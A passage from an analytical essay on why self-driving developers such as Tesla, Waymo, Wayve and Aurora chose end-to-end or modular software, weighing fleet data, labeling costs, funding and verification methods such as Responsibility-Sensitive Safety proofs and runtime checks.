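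Tesla's driverless record is much smaller. By early September, the company had announced 1 million unsupervised robotaxi miles (Dow, 2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*). In December it announced 10 million "autonomous" robotaxi miles, but Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, notes that it was unclear whether these included supervised driving.

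Waymo has a smaller fleet with more sensors per car. Nebot and Berrio Perez estimate that a Waymo vehicle's hardware costs about ten times as much as a comparable Tesla's, which slows the growth of Waymo's fleet. In return, each mile gives Waymo more information. Lidar measures distance directly, and *VESPA* (2025) notes that detectors using lidar consistently outperform camera-only ones, though mainly for objects with distinctive shapes. Those measurements also help with labeling, since an annotator or a program doesn't have to guess from an image how far away an object is.

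Bagnell says Aurora built its own annotation system because no vendor could provide the quality it needed. He reports that better data has usually improved Aurora's driving more than better learning methods have. Aurora built and tested end-to-end systems with no readable stages before settling on a design with readable predictions. Bagnell attributes this choice to verification, though he was writing to promote Aurora's approach.

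A large fleet makes imitation more attractive, but fleet size alone does not determine which design a developer chooses. Wayve adopted end-to-end learning with a far smaller fleet than Tesla's, and has relied on partners' vehicles, including grocery delivery vans. Mobileye kept its divided design even though its products are in a great many cars.

### Why supervision came before proof

Tesla could collect supervised miles before its software was safe enough to drive alone. Its system remains Level 2 driver assistance, in which the human driver is responsible at all times, according to TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026).

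A driver who corrects the software's mistakes can greatly reduce crashes. Let r be the rate at which the software makes mistakes that would cause a crash, and q the share of those mistakes that the driver fails to correct. The crash rate from such mistakes is then r × q. Suppose the software makes one such mistake every 1,000 miles and the driver corrects 999 out of 1,000. The car will crash this way once every million miles, about half the rate of reported crashes for human drivers in Kalra and Paddock's figures. Without the driver, the same software would crash at about 500 times that human rate.

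This arrangement let Tesla sell a product and gather data while r was still high. Its customers paid for the cars and supplied the attention that kept q low. Their corrections were also useful. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe interventions as a weak training signal that developers can collect at scale without labeling every frame. The signal is noisy because drivers also take over when the software is merely slow or when they change their minds about where to go.

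But we can't work out r from r × q alone. If the software improves tenfold, to one dangerous mistake in 10,000 miles, and drivers trust it so much that they correct only 99 out of 100 mistakes, the crash rate stays at one in a million miles. If drivers instead pay closer attention, the crash rate can fall without any improvement in the software.

A robotaxi company needs convincing evidence of safety before it can remove the driver and collect driverless miles, the data Waymo valued most. Until then, it has to pay test drivers. Tesla's customers supervise its cars, so Tesla could collect billions of supervised miles without a strong safety case. This difference probably shaped the two companies' demand for evidence more than the price of labels did.

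Waymo argues that driverless cars encounter situations that a human supervisor in the car may unconsciously resolve. This is plausible because a driver who takes over early prevents the car from recording what the software would have done next.

### Finding the rare events

Most recorded driving is repetitive, so engineers have to select what is worth keeping. For example, when Tesla wanted to improve how its software handled other cars cutting into its lane, engineers wrote a query describing the event and sent it to the fleet. Whenever a car's computer detected a match, it saved and uploaded about ten seconds of video. After a few days, Tesla might have 10,000 clips. They needed little annotation because the end of each clip showed that the other car had moved over, so the earlier frames could be used as examples of a car about to cut in.

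A larger fleet encounters rare events more often. Teslas in the United States cover roughly 80 million miles a day under manual control, so they encounter a one-in-a-million-mile event about 80 times a day. Waymo, which drives millions of miles a week, would encounter it only a few times a week. Tesla doesn't have to upload most of its driving data, as long as it can recognize the few seconds it wants.

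That condition is hard to meet. A query for cars changing lanes works only if the car's software can already detect cars and lanes, which Tesla had taught it to do with labels. If the software fails to detect a type of object, a query for that object won't find the failures. Driver interventions and disagreements between the driver and the software can reveal some of them. But if a half-hidden child stays on the sidewalk, the driver may not react, and neither the query nor the log will flag the moment, even though the car was going too fast to be safe if the child had stepped into the road.

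No one knows how much data is enough, either. According to Electrek, Elon Musk first indicated that driving without supervision would need 6 billion miles of data, then raised the figure to 10 billion. Customers' cars have since passed 10 billion miles and still require a supervising driver.

### The case for learning from the fleet

Supporters of end-to-end learning have better arguments than cheap data, including the diversity of that data. Tesla's cars are in every US state, and their owners drive in conditions that no test program would schedule. Nebot and Berrio Perez report that networks trained on millions of hours of such driving learned to respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and unusual pedestrian behavior without anyone writing rules for them. Networks also pick up the unwritten conventions of merging and giving way, which Nebot and Berrio Perez see as a reason such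 systems feel natural to passengers.

Labels contain only what someone decided to include. *AutoExpert* (2025) describes the usual procedure, in which experts write guidelines and hired annotators follow them to draw boxes around specific classes of object. Annotators will draw a box around a person crossing the road, but they may not be told to record whether she has noticed the car. A human driver who sees that she is looking at her phone will slow down, and the recorded braking preserves some of that judgment even though nobody labeled its cause. The same applies when a driver brakes for a ball rolling into a residential street.

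Labeling every relevant detail separately would also treat the details as equally important when they are not. A half-meter error in a parked car's position matters a great deal if the lane is narrow but hardly at all if the car is across the road. End-to-end training accounts for this because the correction that reaches the perception part depends on how much that part's output affected the path.

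Human labels contain mistakes, too. *VRSO* shows examples from the Waymo Open Dataset in which annotators missed a road sign or drew boxes that didn't cover their targets. Its examples favor its own labeling method, so they don't show how common such errors are. Koopman told Yoshida that with ample training data, end-to-end learning eliminates both labeling errors and programmers' mistakes. Mauricio Muñoz, an engineer at AI Sweden, added that the approach turns the difficult job of coordinating subsystems into "a data problem."

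Muñoz also said the drawbacks are that a large network can learn shortcuts that happened to work in the training data, and that finding which data caused a malfunction becomes nearly impossible. If drivers usually brake when the car ahead shows its brake lights, a network might learn to brake for the lights and give too little weight to the distance. Its driving would match the recordings until a car with broken brake lights stopped in front of it. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University, told Yoshida that end-to-end systems could fail when conditions no longer match the patterns in their training data.

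Nebot and Berrio Perez accept that imitation works poorly for rare situations, because there are few examples and people respond inconsistently. They describe a second training stage in which developers reward the network for safe behavior in selected and simulated scenes. Someone has to define what counts as safe, so this stage also depends on human judgment, expressed as a reward instead of a label. This is compatible with the main argument for fleet data, that a developer shouldn't have to list in advance everything that matters on a road.

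### When software does the labeling

Automatic labeling has outdated the old price comparison. Labeling software can be more accurate than the software in the car because it has more time, larger computers and access to what happened next. For example, once the pedestrian behind the parked van is in full view, a program can trace her movement backward and label the earlier frames in which only her head or foot was visible. The car's detector can then train on those frames.

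Tesla was doing this by 2021. CleanTechnica reports that it used clips of 45 to 60 seconds and combined different cars' recordings of the same place. By 2022 its system handled about half a million clips a day, according to Wccftech.

Digital Trends reports a claim by Tesla from that period that 12 hours of automated work on a computing cluster replaced 5 million hours of manual labeling. Touretzky (2022), in *notes from Tesla's AI Day*, understood the number as 5 million hours of manually labeled video. That is very unlikely, because at $80,000 per hour of video the labels would have cost $400 billion, or $4 billion even if lane labels were a hundred times cheaper than boxes. Five million hours of labor is more believable, since it would occupy 1,000 people for about two and a half years. The claim is still Tesla's own, and it compares human hours with hours on a whole cluster of computers.

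*Auto-Labeling Data for Object Detection* (2025) makes a more careful comparison for flat boxes in images. Its method labeled the training images of four datasets in 1.27 hours for $1.18, while human labeling would have taken 6,703 hours and cost about $124,000. The paper scores detectors by average precision, counting a detection as correct if it overlaps the true box enough. Its figures for precision per dollar imply an average score of about 0.38 after training on automatic labels and 0.44 after training on human ones. Detectors trained on the automatic labels therefore performed about 85% as well, using labels that cost roughly a hundred-thousandth as much.

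This result is less certain for driving. One of the four datasets consists of driving images, but the paper calls automatic labeling fully viable only for two collections of everyday photographs and for similar uses. The missing 15% could also include many of the objects that matter most in driving.

Three-dimensional labels are harder. *Drones as Annotators* (2026) points out that a vehicle hidden from the car's sensors leaves no evidence to label it from, and that distant objects leave little. The researchers therefore added views from drones. Detectors trained on the resulting labels were competitive with those trained on human labels when the scoring required moderate overlap with the true box. That result doesn't show how well they would do when a car needs precise positions.

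Companies commonly combine software with people. Aurora processes each recording with a version of its driving system that has access to later frames, and human experts check the result. Waymo uses automatic labelers to categorize the driving it selects for retraining.

Simulation removes the labeling step. Engineers who place a pedestrian behind a simulated van know exactly where she is in every frame, and they can create thousands of variations without endangering anyone. In Waymo's closed-loop simulations, surrounding traffic also reacts to the car, unlike traffic in a replayed recording. Bagnell says Aurora simulated fatal tractor-trailer collisions that occurred on its Dallas-to-Houston route from 2018 to 2022, and that its system would have avoided all of them. Because human drivers had these crashes, the test could not reveal crashes that only a computer would cause.

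### Cheap labels and reliable ones

Automatic labels are more useful for training than for testing. A detector can learn well from labels that contain a few errors, but a test can't establish a failure rate lower than the error rate of its answer key. In general,

P(part is wrong) ≤ P(part disagrees with key) + P(key is wrong).

Suppose a detector agrees with the answer key on all 100,000 independent samples. The method from Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's 2016 paper would put its rate of disagreement with the key at no more than about 1.5 in 10,000. But if the key is wrong once in 100 samples, the tester can conclude only that the detector fails no more than about once in 100, a bound almost 70 times weaker.

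In the worst case, the detector and the labels used to test it contain the same mistakes. If a labeling program misses people in wheelchairs, they will be left out of the training labels, and the car's detector will learn to miss them too. If the developer then tests the detector with labels from the same program, the two will match and the test won't reveal the mistake. Different sensors, a different labeling program or human checks can prevent this, but each adds to the cost, especially for half-hidden and unusual objects.

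### Does the pressure still hold in 2026?

The timing suggests that labeling cost was not Tesla's main reason for moving to a single network. By 2022 the company claimed to have automated millions of hours of annotation, and it released the network in 2024. Labels for the readable stages were therefore already much cheaper when Tesla removed those stages from its driving path. Tesla may still have wanted to save on checking labels and maintaining the code between modules, but the huge supply of recorded driving was probably a bigger reason than the remaining cost of labels.

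In 2025, Yoshida still described the disappearance of labeling costs as "a huge win for corporations." She may be right about companies that enter the field late and don't have their own annotation system. *VESPA* and *AutoExpert* also called annotation costly that year, but researchers who propose to automate a task have reason to emphasize its expense, and university groups don't have Tesla's recordings or Waymo's tools.

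Waymo gives a different reason for merging its many specialized modules into fewer, larger models. It says the old arrangement had become "modular spaghetti" that was impossible to maintain at scale. Its labels were not the problem, and it kept an object list and a separate validation layer. For a company with good automatic labeling, whether to keep a readable output now seems to be mostly an engineering decision.

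The advantage of a large fleet has lasted longer, because automatic labeling can't produce recordings of events that nobody has encountered. Mobileye published several articles in May 2026 on finding rare scenarios and using them for targeted training, so companies on both sides of the architectural divide are now searching for such events. Simulation can fill some of the gaps, but engineers first have to imagine an event or find it on the road.

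Accurate labels for the hardest cases are still expensive, and developers need them mainly to test whether a readable stage works. A developer without such a stage has little use for them. A developer with one can avoid the expense by testing it only on easy cases, and an outsider who sees only the overall score would have trouble noticing.

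## How did funding shape the choice?

Developers of self-driving software have to pay engineers, annotators and test drivers for years before customers cover the cost. Let b be the amount a developer loses each year, T the number of years until revenue covers its costs, and K the most its funders are prepared to lose. The developer stays in business if, roughly,

b × T ≤ K.

A patient funder raises K. The choice of customer mostly affects T, because some customers will pay for software that still needs a human driver. A car owner sits in the driver's seat anyway and supervises for free. A freight company has to pay its drivers, and the law limits how long they can work, so a truck that still needs a driver saves the company little. Aurora (2026), for example, advertises a 1,000-mile driverless route between Phoenix and Fort Worth, well beyond the legal limit on driving hours.

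Architecture can lower b. One saving is the smaller staff that Koopman described to Yoshida. He also said that end-to-end learning lets companies "increase velocity" and takes "a lot less work to get the first 90% working." The remaining 10% matters most once there is no driver, so the savings are most useful to a developer that has little money and whose customers accept supervision. Koopman's remarks explain why end-to-end learning is attractive, but he made them in 2025, so they don't show why any company adopted it years earlier.

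### Who paid, and for how long?

Google's self-driving project started in 2009, and Chris Urmson led it until 2016, according to Index Ventures' *Driven*. The project became Waymo, which Google's parent company, Alphabet, funded for years. In February 2026, outside investors led a $16 billion round that valued Waymo at $126 billion, with Alphabet still the majority investor. Waymo's *Accelerating our global growth* reports that the company was then providing more than 400,000 rides a week. Few companies could have spent 17 years building a service to that scale.

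Wayve raised $1.2 billion in the same month at a valuation of $8.6 billion, as Wayve (2026) announced. It started in 2017 with $1.5 million, according to *Reimagining the road to self-driving cars*, a retrospective by SoftBank Vision Fund, one of its investors. At about $80,000 to label an hour of driving, the $1.5 million would have paid for less than 19 hours.

Wayve raised another $20 million in 2019, according to University of Cambridge's *Wayve unveils self-driving car trials in central London*. By January 2022 it had raised $258 million in total, according to University of Cambridge's *Meet Alex Kendall*, a profile of Wayve's co-founder and chief executive. Cruise, the robotaxi company that General Motors owned, had operating losses of more than $10 billion from 2016 to the end of 2024, according to Silicon UK's *GM Kills Cruise Robotaxi Business, After Funding Is Pulled*. On average,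 Cruise lost about as much every three months as Wayve had raised by January 2022.

Wayve spent slowly even after raising $1.05 billion in 2024. In February 2026, Kendall said the company still had the "vast majority" of that money, according to Reuters' *UK self-driving startup Wayve raises $1.2bln from investors including Mercedes, Stellantis*. Wayve had raised about $1.3 billion in total before the 2026 round, so if 60% of the 2024 money was left, it had spent less than $700 million of its investors' money in almost nine years. Aurora's operations used $581 million in 2025 alone, according to edgar.tools' *Aurora Innovation, Inc*.

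Wayve's investors have also needed patience, because the first consumer cars with its software are due in 2027, ten years after the company began. Wayve could afford to take that long because its spending was low.

Tesla and Mobileye could more easily shorten the wait for revenue because both could sell supervised systems, Tesla to car owners and Mobileye to carmakers. But early revenue didn't lead them to the same architecture, since only Tesla gave up its modular design.

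### Aurora and Wayve

Aurora started in January 2017 and raised $90 million in February 2018, according to SiliconANGLE's *Self-driving car startup Aurora raises $90M* (2018). Wayve also started in 2017, so the two companies had access to the same published research, but they now have very different customers.

Aurora sells driverless freight. Its software, which it calls "Verifiable AI," combines learned components with explicit traffic rules. In 2025, the company had $3 million in revenue and lost $816 million. By mid-2026 it had $1.2 billion in liquid funds, according to Quartr's *Aurora Innovation (AUR) Q4 2024 earnings summary*, which also covers later results. At the 2025 rate of spending, this would last about two years. Aurora expects its operations to generate more cash than they use in 2028, so if that is delayed by a year, it could have to raise money from investors again.

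Wayve licenses its software to carmakers, which build the cars. Mercedes-Benz, Nissan and Stellantis, all potential customers, invested in the 2026 round. According to Tech.eu's *Wayve raises $1.2B at $8.6B valuation to scale embodied AI*, the first consumer version will steer and navigate under a driver's supervision. The article also describes plans for robotaxis that Uber will own and operate, so Wayve would not have to pay for a fleet.

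Wayve and Uber began offering rides in those robotaxis in London on September 3, 2026 (Wayve, 2026). Nordqvist (2026) reports in *Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London* that a licensed driver still sits behind the wheel and that the city's transport authority approved up to 15 vehicles for a year. Since passengers pay nothing extra and each car needs a driver, the service can gather experience but can't yet save on labor.

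This comparison suggests that the companies chose differently because their customers want different things. Aurora's customers want driverless trucks, so Aurora needs strong evidence before it can sell much, and readable stages help provide that evidence. Wayve's customers will accept a supervised product, so Wayve can do without readable stages for longer.

The history of the two companies doesn't fit this explanation. In February 2018, before it turned to trucks, Aurora planned to supply carmakers. Xconomy's *Aurora, Led by Google and Tesla Driverless Car Vets, Lands $90M* quotes the investor Reid Hoffman, who wrote that Aurora's mission was to serve "all automotive manufacturers, not just one." He listed perception, forecasting and motion planning among the software's capabilities. An investor's list is weak evidence about how the software worked, but this one matches the stages of a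 modular system. Korosec (2018) reported in *This Company Is Set to Become a Driving Force* that Volkswagen had already been working with Aurora for six months. Aurora seems to have divided its software into stages while it was pursuing carmakers, the customers Wayve has now.

Wayve's customers changed too. In 2022 it was preparing delivery trials with commercial fleets. In Sequoia Capital's 2025 interview *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, Kendall recalled that Wayve had tried several ways of reaching the market while staying committed to end-to-end learning. He was speaking in retrospect, but the 2022 profile supports his account.

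### Does the customer explain more than the money?

Other developers make the customer explanation look weaker still. FreightWaves contrasts Aurora with Waabi, a company that also builds driverless trucks but relies on end-to-end AI. Each type of customer has bought, or is trying out, both kinds of design:

| Who pays | Modular or hybrid design | Design promoted as end-to-end |
|---|---|---|
| Carmakers | Mobileye; Aurora's plan in 2018 | Wayve |
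| Freight companies | Aurora | Waabi |
| Car owners | Tesla before 2024 | Tesla since 2024 |
| Ride-hailing passengers | Waymo | Wayve with Uber, supervised |

The right-hand column may overstate the contrast, because a system trained end to end can still have readable stages. Waabi's trucks would be a much weaker counterexample if engineers could read and test what passes between their driving system's parts. Tesla's case doesn't have this problem, because the company sold supervised software to the same kind of customer before and after it changed its design.

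Kendall gives one reason why customers might favor an end-to-end design. A supplier to many carmakers has to handle different sensors and vehicles, and he says Wayve would be overloaded if it built a separate network for each. Instead, it trains one large model and adapts it, and more than 99% of the cost and effort goes into the shared model. The economic argument is sensible, but Mobileye, which also supplies many carmakers, came to the opposite conclusion.

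The amount of capital doesn't explain the choice any better. Wayve kept the same basic approach as its total funding rose from $1.5 million to $2.8 billion. Tesla had a large annotation team and still moved to a single network. If a lack of money had been the main reason for end-to-end learning, one would expect at least some developers to abandon it once they were well funded.

Lack of money may still have mattered at the start. With $1.5 million, Wayve couldn't have hired the engineers and annotators that a large modular system required. But its founders' backgrounds could account for both the small budget and the design. BloombergQuint's *Greylock Buys Into Self-Driving Startup Packed With Star Power* (2018) reported that Aurora's founders had been executives in self-driving projects at Google, Tesla and Uber. Their record helped them raise money quickly, and they had experience with the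 industry's usual methods. Kendall was a doctoral student in deep learning with no such record, and he might have built the same system even with $90 million.

Customers affected how much evidence a developer needed before it could earn money and how much inspection it had to be able to offer, even if they didn't determine how it first designed its software. According to *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026), Aurora dates its driverless miles from April 2025, more than eight years after the company started, and had driven 440,000 of them by June 2026. Before those miles began, Aurora had to persuade itself and its partners that the trucks could do without a driver, a test that Tesla's supervised software didn't face. Even afterward, a partner asked for an observer on board, and Aurora needed a new fleet of trucks to operate without one.

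### Beliefs, methods and safety duties

Wayve published its technical reasons early on. In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) object that engineers have to specify and tune each component of a modular system separately. They argue that such systems are hard to extend to more difficult driving because the components depend on one another in complicated ways. They also want cars to drive without detailed maps that someone has to make and maintain.

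Their experiment was cheap. A small network used the image from one camera and the car's speed and steering angle to choose a steering angle and a target speed. Its reward depended on how far the car drove before the safety driver took over. The network learned to follow a lane in a handful of attempts, without labeled objects or recordings of human driving. This took about 20 minutes in a Renault Twizy, a small two-seat electric car, according to New Atlas' *AI Algorithm Teaches a Car to Drive From Scratch in 20 Minutes* (2018). Following a lane is a very small part of driving, so the result gave investors a reason to fund further research but little reason to expect a safe product.

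In the same article, Wayve's co-founder Amar Shah said that the missing piece was "intelligent algorithms, not more sensors, rules and maps." Neither he nor the paper gave lack of money as a reason for the design. They were aware of cost, since tuning every component takes staff and the paper remarks that a developer could spend without limit on sensors. A start-up looking for investors would also have had little reason to admit that it couldn't afford the alternative. Still, the documents from the time give more direct evidence of technical belief than of financial pressure.

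Later accounts mostly agree. Kendall says his 2017 presentation to investors already opened with end-to-end learning. He credits "resource constraints" with forcing his team to innovate, and a colleague told SoftBank Vision Fund that having only five cars made them look for algorithms that could learn from limited data. In both accounts, scarcity influenced how Wayve trained its system after it had chosen the general approach. But both speakers profit if the original choice looks farsighted, and founders may remember their early convictions as firmer than they were.

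The methods available when a company started better explain the older developers' choices. Google began its project before deep learning became the standard way to recognize objects in images, so the practical choice was to divide the task and write much of the software by hand. Bagnell, one of Aurora's founders, points out that researchers had tried end-to-end driving for decades, but an old idea can become practical only when computers and training methods improve. The available methods can't explain why Aurora and Wayve differed, since the two companies started in the same year, but their founders had different experience with those methods. SoftBank Vision Fund reports that Kendall, one of Wayve's founders, became convinced of their potential during his doctorate, when a network trained on just 300 labeled images from Cambridge worked on road scenes around the world.

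The explanation that safety duties drove the choice fits Aurora and Waymo best. Aurora argues that the traffic code contains clear rules that every driver must follow, and that developers should build these into a self-driving system rather than rely on it to learn them. A Waymo spokesperson told Yoshida that end-to-end models alone "aren't enough" to guarantee safety and performance at scale. Both companies gave these explanations in 2024 or later, when they had designs to defend, so the explanations don't establish what anyone thought at the beginning. The evidence is better for Mobileye, whose researchers published their mathematical case for dividing the driving task in 2016, though the company had a product based on that approach to sell.

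A safety feature can also save money. Waymo says that its readable outputs help it check the car's decisions, run efficient simulations at very large scale and provide feedback for training. Checking decisions is purely a safety benefit, but the simulations and feedback would be worth having even if no regulator or passenger asked for evidence. A company can therefore truthfully give safety as its reason for a readable stage while also having an economic one.

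Of these explanations, the founders' beliefs best account for the original difference between Aurora and Wayve. Funding may have influenced which beliefs were practical to act on, but the public documents don't show that it created those beliefs.

### Why Argo AI and Cruise closed

Even if founders chose the designs, funders could have decided which ones survived. Ford invested $1 billion in Argo AI in February 2017 (Fortune, 2018). At the time, Ford expected to bring Level 4 technology, which drives without human supervision in certain areas or conditions, broadly to market by 2021 (Just Auto). Volkswagen later became an equal partner, and by 2022 each company held about 39% of Argo, according to *Ford reports net loss on decision to shift spending from Argo AI*.

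Argo closed in October 2022 after failing to attract new investors, and Ford wrote down its stake by $2.7 billion, according to AutoInformed. Volkswagen withdrew after Ford did, people familiar with the matter told Fortune (2022). Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, said that "profitable, fully autonomous vehicles at scale are a long way off." On a call with analysts, Ford cited an estimate that companies had invested more than $100 billion in Level 4 driving without anyone finding a profitable business model at scale. Ford had planned for a T of about four years in the inequality and no longer knew how long T would be.

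GM gave similar reasons when it stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi work in December 2024. GM (2024) cited growing competition and the time and resources needed to expand the business. It expected the restructuring to save more than $1 billion a year. Its chief executive, Mary Barra, told analysts that running and expanding a robotaxi business takes "quite a bit of capital," according to RetailWire's *General Motors Abandons Cruise Robotaxi Plans* (2024).

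Cruise had also damaged its reputation. One of its robotaxis dragged a woman in San Francisco in 2023, and the company agreed to pay a $500,000 fine for lying about it, according to AP's *GM to retreat from robotaxis* (2024). The crash may have made GM less willing to keep funding Cruise, though GM's announcement doesn't mention it. Transport Topics' *GM to Wind Down Robotaxi Operations Championed by CEO Barra* described the robotaxi market as costly and "full of reputational pitfalls" for the company.

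Both carmakers gave their reasons when they made the decisions, so their statements are better evidence than a founder's recollection. They are evidence that funders lost patience with driverless services. Farley and GM gave business reasons, and neither blamed the way engineers had divided up the software. According to SoftBank Vision Fund's retrospective account, every industry leader used a modular design in 2017. If so, a developer in the following years would almost certainly have used one, whether it failed or succeeded.

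Yoshida groups Cruise with Waymo as a modular developer. Cruise lost its funding, while Waymo expanded and later raised $16 billion, so modular design can't explain why only one of them survived. Showing that funders selected an architecture would require comparing modular and end-to-end companies with similar products, budgets and safety records. The early robotaxi industry had too few well-funded end-to-end developers for that comparison.

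Ford and GM moved their money into systems that rely on a human driver at least some of the time. GM's Super Cruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel but requires them to watch the road, was already available on more than 20 models. Either architecture could be used in a supervised product like that, but this shift reduced the immediate need for the evidence that readable stages help provide.

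## Which safety checks does each architecture allow?

A developer that wants to remove the human driver needs evidence from several kinds of checks. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* describes twelve criteria that the company applies before it introduces a new vehicle, enters a new city or releases safety-relevant software, because no single metric or method can establish safety. The methods need different information, and some architectures supply more of it than others:

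| Method | What it needs | Modular | Monolithic | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing requirements to parts | A defined job for each part | Yes | Only for the whole car | For the readable parts |
| Testing intermediate outputs | Readable outputs and correct answers | Yes | Only for added side outputs | Yes, except for embeddings |
| Formal proof | A precise rule and a controller simple enough to analyze | For simple planners | Rarely | For a simple backup controller |
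| Runtime check | The proposed action and a measurement of the surroundings | Yes | If the developer adds separate perception | Yes |
| Closed-loop simulation | Traffic that reacts and inputs the system accepts | Object lists or sensor data | Sensor data only | Usually both |
| Statistical testing | A great deal of driving and a count of failures | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Tracing requirements to parts

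Engineers usually start with a requirement for the whole vehicle and divide it among the parts. For example, a truck may be required to move off at a green light when the junction is clear. Perception then has to detect the color of the light, prediction has to predict whether crossing vehicles will stop, and planning has to start the truck if the light is green and those vehicles are expected to stop. An auditor can trace the requirement to the test results for each part and see whether any part wasn't tested.

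ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for failures in electronics and software, requires this kind of traceability. But Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a car with no hardware failures or software bugs can still "crash into everyone and everything" if its driving decisions are bad. The Uber car that crashed in Tempe reported no faults during its trip.

In a monolithic network, no particular group of numbers is dedicated to reading traffic lights, so the requirement applies only to the whole truck. The developer can still trace the requirement to the training data and might discover, for example, that the recordings contain few green arrows. That is useful, but it doesn't show how the network meets the requirement. In a hybrid system, engineers can trace the requirement as far as the readable outputs, but the embeddings that pass between the same components have no requirement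 of their own.

### A truck that stays put at a green light

In Bagnell's green-light example, Aurora's engineers check whether the software missed the signal, misread its color, or wrongly expected another driver to run a red light. If the software got all three right, the fault is in the decision itself.

Suppose the log shows a green light and a prediction that an approaching car will cross the junction, but the recording shows that the car braked and stopped. Engineers can collect more examples of drivers who brake late for a red light, then retrain and retest the predictor. Bagnell says they should also find out why their earlier tests missed the problem.

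He says that engineers can only find more data, retrain and hope when an end-to-end network has no defined parts inside. This is a little too pessimistic, because they can also remove the approaching car from the recording and run the network again, as with the parked van. If the truck now moves, the car influenced the decision to wait. But the network may have wrongly predicted that the car would run the light, or it may have correctly predicted the stop and still held the truck back because a car was nearby. Removing the car makes the truck move in both cases, so engineers can't tell from the experiment which fault to repair.

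Engineers can still test the repair. If the retrained network moves off correctly in 300 independent recordings of similar junctions, the formula from Kalra and Paddock gives 95% confidence that it fails in fewer than about 1% of such cases. However, retraining may have changed how the network drives everywhere else, so engineers have to repeat their other tests. The developer of a modular system has fewer tests to repeat because the light detector hasn't changed, but still has to retest the whole truck because the planner now receives different predictions.

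Bagnell acknowledges two limits of readable outputs. They help only if they divide the task in the right places, and driving is a favorable case because traffic law already defines things like the state of a signal. They also don't show how the system produced them. A person may be able to say "I thought the light was red" without knowing why she thought so, and Bagnell expects no more from a statistical model. If Aurora's light detector reads green as red, engineers can use the log to trace the fault to the detector, but they can't read the learned network inside it. Their problem is still much smaller than with a monolithic driver, because the detector has one job and every test image has a known answer.

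### A proof about following distance

A formal proof covers every case that satisfies its assumptions, including cases that nobody thought to test. The best-known attempt to apply proof to driving is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues published in 2017. It turns common-sense duties, such as not hitting the car in front and taking care where visibility is poor, into mathematical conditions.

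The simplest condition concerns one car following another in the same lane. In the worst case, the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can, while the rear car accelerates for its whole response time before it starts to brake. The rear car is safe if it can still stop behind the front car, which requires a gap of at least

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b_r) − v_f² / (2b_f),

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, a is the rear car's maximum acceleration, b_r is the braking that the rear car can be relied on to achieve, and b_f is the hardest braking expected of the front car.

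Take two cars at 30 m/s, or about 67 mph, with a response time of 0.5 seconds, a maximum acceleration of 3 m/s², and braking of 4 m/s² behind and 8 m/s² ahead. During the response time, the rear car travels

30 × 0.5 + ½ × 3 × 0.5² = 15.4 meters

and reaches 31.5 m/s. It then needs 31.5² / 8 = 124.0 meters to stop. The front car stops in 30² / 16 = 56.3 meters. The difference, and so the minimum gap, is about 83 meters, which the rear car covers in 2.8 seconds.

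Most of that gap comes from assuming that the front car brakes twice as hard as the rear one. If the rear car could also rely on braking at 8 m/s², 21 meters would be enough. If it could rely on only 4 m/s² and the front car might stop instantly, it would need 139 meters. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that assuming very hard braking ahead makes the proof apply in more situations but leads to driving so defensive that traffic can't flow normally. They want regulators to help choose the values. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, cites a published set of values with the same braking rates but a response time of 0.3 seconds and an acceleration of 2 m/s². At 30 m/s, those values give a gap of 70 meters.

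The proof works by induction. The rear car starts with a safe gap and may drive as it likes while the gap remains safe. Once the gap becomes unsafe, the car has to start braking within the response time and continue until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The formula leaves enough room for the car to do this without hitting the one in front. When the gap is next safe, the same reasoning applies.

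Strauss and Mitsch (2023) checked such a proof by computer in *Slow Down, Move Over*. They described the rule and the motion of the two cars in a formal language and used KeYmaera X, a theorem prover, to show that no controller following the rule would cause a collision. They then derived Python code from the model while preserving the guarantee.

### When the measurements are wrong

The proof covers the rule and any controller that follows it, but not whether the car has measured the gap and the speeds correctly. Suppose the front car is going 25 m/s, but the rear car's perception software reports 30. The rule then permits a gap of 83 meters when the true requirement is 100. If the front car brakes at the maximum rate the rule assumes, and the rear car responds at the last permitted moment and brakes at only 4 m/s², the rear car will hit the front car at about 12 m/s, or 26 mph. If the software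 doesn't detect the front car at all, the rear car won't apply the rule to it.

A developer can allow for an error whose maximum size is known. If the perception software never overestimates the front car's speed by more than 5 m/s, keeping 100 meters instead of 83 restores the guarantee. But someone has to show that this limit holds, which means testing the software on labeled data. Hasuo identifies neural networks as a major source of such errors and describes research on rules that allow for them.

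Strauss and Mitsch also produced monitors that check, while the car is driving, whether the observed motion still fits the assumptions of the proof. A monitor would detect the front car braking harder than 8 m/s², but it too depends on the measurements it receives.

RSS also needs a separate rule for each kind of driving situation. Hasuo notes that the number of situations is huge and that even the simple rule for following another car takes a nontrivial proof. RSS is meant only to keep a car from causing a crash, not to keep it out of every crash, because a car with others on every side cannot avoid one that swerves into it.

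Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that the definition of RSS does not require a modular system. The rule does need positions and speeds, which a modular system already calculates. Proving that a large learned planner always obeys the rule is much harder, because such planners combine machine learning with complicated numerical calculations. Hasuo therefore recommends putting the rule in a separate mechanism that can override the planner.

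### Runtime checks

Hasuo describes a system in which a complex controller drives most of the time. A simple decision module monitors the RSS conditions, and when one is about to be violated, it hands control to a backup controller that brakes as the rule prescribes. The complex controller can resume control once the gap is safe again. The proof has to cover only the decision module and the backup, so the complex controller can be a black box. In situations that no rule covers, the complex controller operates on a best-effort basis.

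This is a serious answer to the claim that monolithic networks can't be verified. If the measurements were correct, the guarantee would hold in every situation the rules cover, however badly the network drove. But the monolithic network outputs only an action. The decision module also needs to know where the other cars are, so the developer has to add a perception system with readable outputs. That makes the system a hybrid, and testing the perception system requires the labels that the developer may have hoped to avoid.

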